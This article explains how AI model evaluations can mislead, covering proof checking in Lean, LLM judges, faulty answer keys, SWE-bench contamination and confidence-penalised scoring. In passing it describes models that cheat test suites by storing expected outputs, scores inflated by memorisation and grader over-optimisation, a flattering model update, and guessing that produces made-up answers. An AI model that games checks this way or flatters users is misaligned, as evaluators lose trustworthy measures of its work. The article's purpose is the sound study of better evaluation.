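With web search and one run each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Both models are clearly very good at such calculations, but the test is only weak evidence of which is better. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, so they differed on only three. If the two were equally likely to win each of those, the same model would win all three a quarter of the time.

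### Programs that can check an answer nobody has

A verifier lets the evaluator score answers to questions that nobody has solved. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests, which cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss the fault 37% of the time, and 500 will miss it 0.7% of the time. A program written to cheat can pass much more often, for instance by storing the expected outputs.

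A proof checker can verify that a theorem holds in every case. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it doesn't need a reference proof.

The invariant subspace problem is an example of what this makes possible. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is called an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the problem's history. In 2013 Eva Gallardo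 and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap emerged a few days later. Per Enflo also argued for yes in a 2023 preprint.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. An evaluator who had taken a reference answer from the earlier literature might have marked this result wrong. Lean and two outside checkers accepted the formal version, which uses only the three standard axioms.

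Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, but other mistakes produce statements that are true but weaker than intended.

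A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it comes with. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code might assume so. For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

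Sometimes a program can compare the statements too. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Lean's mathematics library, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The evaluator had a reference for the statement and didn't need one for the proof.

For the invariant subspace proof, no program compared the Lean statement with the paper's, so people had to read it. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself traced the statement back to its basic definitions and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had settled the question for the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s. Go Check Yourself also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and the proof then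 failed, as it should. Finally, it ran the proof through three independently written checkers, because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through and the three programs are unlikely to share such a bug.

The statement is harder to read when its definitions are long. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have checked them all carefully, and the proof itself is the best evidence that they are right. This view is reasonable because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and so impossible to prove.

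### Human and model judges

When neither a reference answer nor a verifier exists, evaluators often ask people to compare answers from two models and report how often each model wins. This takes many comparisons, because with only 100, chance alone typically moves the win rate by about five points. A win rate is also relative, so it can't show whether either model is good enough to use. People can judge only what they understand, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors as tasks approach expert difficulty.

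Using a language model as the judge is far cheaper. Evaluators usually validate the judge by how often it agrees with experts, which can be misleading if most answers are good. Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Accepts all the good answers and half the bad ones | 95% | 0.64 | 5 of 10 |

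Cohen's kappa is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two judges with the same acceptance rates would agree if their verdicts were independent. A judge that accepts every answer gets a kappa of zero, even if most of the answers are good. For a judge that will also supply rewards, the rate of accepting bad answers (the last column) matters most, because training makes the bad answers it accepts more common. In *Rubric Dropout*, a weaker judge's scores kept rising late in training while a stronger judge's fell.

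Judges also tend to make the same mistakes as the models they grade, especially if the two learned from similar text. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. The judge, also right 80% of the time, works out each answer itself and approves the model's answer if the two match. The result depends on how much their errors overlap:

| Overlap in errors | Approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
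|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, with the same wrong answer a quarter of the time that both err | 65% | 1.5% |
| The same wrong answer on half of the model's errors, otherwise no overlap | 80% | 12.5% |

In the second row, the approval rate equals the model's true accuracy, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated even though one in eight answers it approves is wrong. An evaluator would have to check individual verdicts to notice these errors. Adding more judges from the same family wouldn't help much, since they would probably approve the same wrong answers.

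Rubrics replace one broad judgment with several smaller ones. A rubric for an explanation of 17 × 6 might give a point each for reaching 102, showing a method and using words a child would know. Each item is easier to judge than overall quality, but a clear explanation that ends in 112 still gets two of the three points. The author can prevent this by making the right answer a condition for getting any points, but the rubric can still miss faults the author didn't anticipate.

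Consistency checks don't need a judge of quality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. At least two of these must be wrong, whatever the correct date is. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. More generally, if a question has just one correct answer, the model's sampled accuracy can't exceed the share of its most common answer. In the multiplication example, the model answers 112 half the time, so its accuracy can be at most 50%, and is actually 25%.

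Consistency therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. If it had answered 2 every time, it would have passed the consistency check with every answer wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts' reference answers can also be flawed. Chandra and colleagues first thought GPT-6 Astra had missed several more of their problems. When asked, the experts who had supplied these problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers were right. An automated review after the final runs found two more prompts that hadn't fully specified a convention, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

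Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the references are wrong, independently of the model's own errors:

| Model's true accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 4% |
| 98% | 6% | 66% |

Hardly anyone would notice the faulty references when evaluating the weaker model, but they account for most of the stronger model's apparent errors. Checking the items where the model and the reference disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did, finds most of the faulty references. It misses cases where the expert and the model made the same mistake, because their answers agree.

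SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark for AI coding, had faults of this kind. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The model gets a project's code and a report of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the project's unit tests then succeed. People had checked the tasks beforehand, which is why the benchmark is called "Verified". But OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, because many of the tests the company audited rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training.

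The two faults made each other worse. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that exposure gave models information they needed to pass underspecified tests. If a test calls a new function by a name that isn't in the problem report, a good programmer who picks another name fails, while a model that has memorized the project's actual fix passes. A rising score then partly measures memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until new benchmarks that models hadn't seen were ready.

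In *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), the coding company Cognition instead evaluates whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. This is closer to what a software project needs, since a maintainer can reject unreadable code even if it passes every test. It is also less certain than a test result, because maintainers can disagree in their judgment of what to merge.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

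Grading a model against an error-free answer key can still encourage bad habits. Kalai and colleagues first explain why a model makes things up after pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that occur only once in a body of text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

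Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. However unsure the model is, admitting ignorance never scores higher on average than guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

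They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability c, the average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when c × (1 − t) > (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold:

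| Threshold | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

This scoring can reverse a ranking. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" got 36.3% right and 22.4% wrong. The ordinary model ranks higher under ordinary grading, but with a threshold of 0.5 it scores −14.0 points per 100 questions, while the more cautious model scores +13.9. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.19, or a threshold of about 0.16, so the cautious model is better unless wrong answers do very little harm.

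Neither of those models was told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold because otherwise only a model that is always right could be best for every use. Evaluators can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty grows. Kalai and colleagues also want this change made in the main benchmarks, since a separate test for made-up facts would have little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewarded guessing.

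However, penalties for wrong answers magnify the effect of errors in the answer key, so high thresholds require unusually reliable keys. At a threshold of 0.9, a right answer scores −9 instead of +1 if the reference is wrong. If 4% of the references are wrong, a perfect model that answers every question averages 0.60 instead of 1.

The same problem arises when a right-or-wrong score is the reward in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes reinforcement learning that improves accuracy but often makes a model's confidence less reliable and increases made-up answers in other areas. Its remedy has the model state a confidence q along with its answer and adds a Brier score to the reward, which comes to

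r = s − (q − s)²

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when it states q = p, and it then equals p². So the model gains by being right more often and also by reporting its chances honestly. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

### Keeping the test separate from the reward

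Once training uses a score as its reward, a rise in that score is no longer independent evidence of improvement, because it may come from over-optimization. Yang and colleagues warn of a harder case, in which the model, the grader and the program that generates new tasks all change together. These three can adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard stays the same. Their survey therefore recommends evaluating the model, the feedback and the tasks separately.

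If the reward came from an exact check, such as whether a product equals 102, an evaluator can reuse that check but needs new problems, as the self-distillation results of Adhinarta and colleagues showed. If the reward came from a judge model, a rubric or an incomplete set of tests, the evaluator also needs a different grader, because new problems won't reveal a habit that the original grader wrongly rewards everywhere. The new grader should differ in substance from the original, but OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was too similar to the reward used in training.

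Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a test also makes the test a less reliable measure of the chosen version, even if the test is never used to compute a gradient. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions and scores each on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of two points. The best score will, by chance, be about 3.7 points too high on average. Developers avoid this by choosing the version on one set of problems and reporting its score on another set that they haven't yet looked at.

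Keeping problems out of pre-training is harder, because the training text includes much of the internet. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors to provide solutions that nobody could look up and not to publish them in the near future. But some of the experts had used AI tools while solving the problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out a leak. One solution appeared in the literature soon after the experiments. The problems are now public, so later models may have been trained on them.
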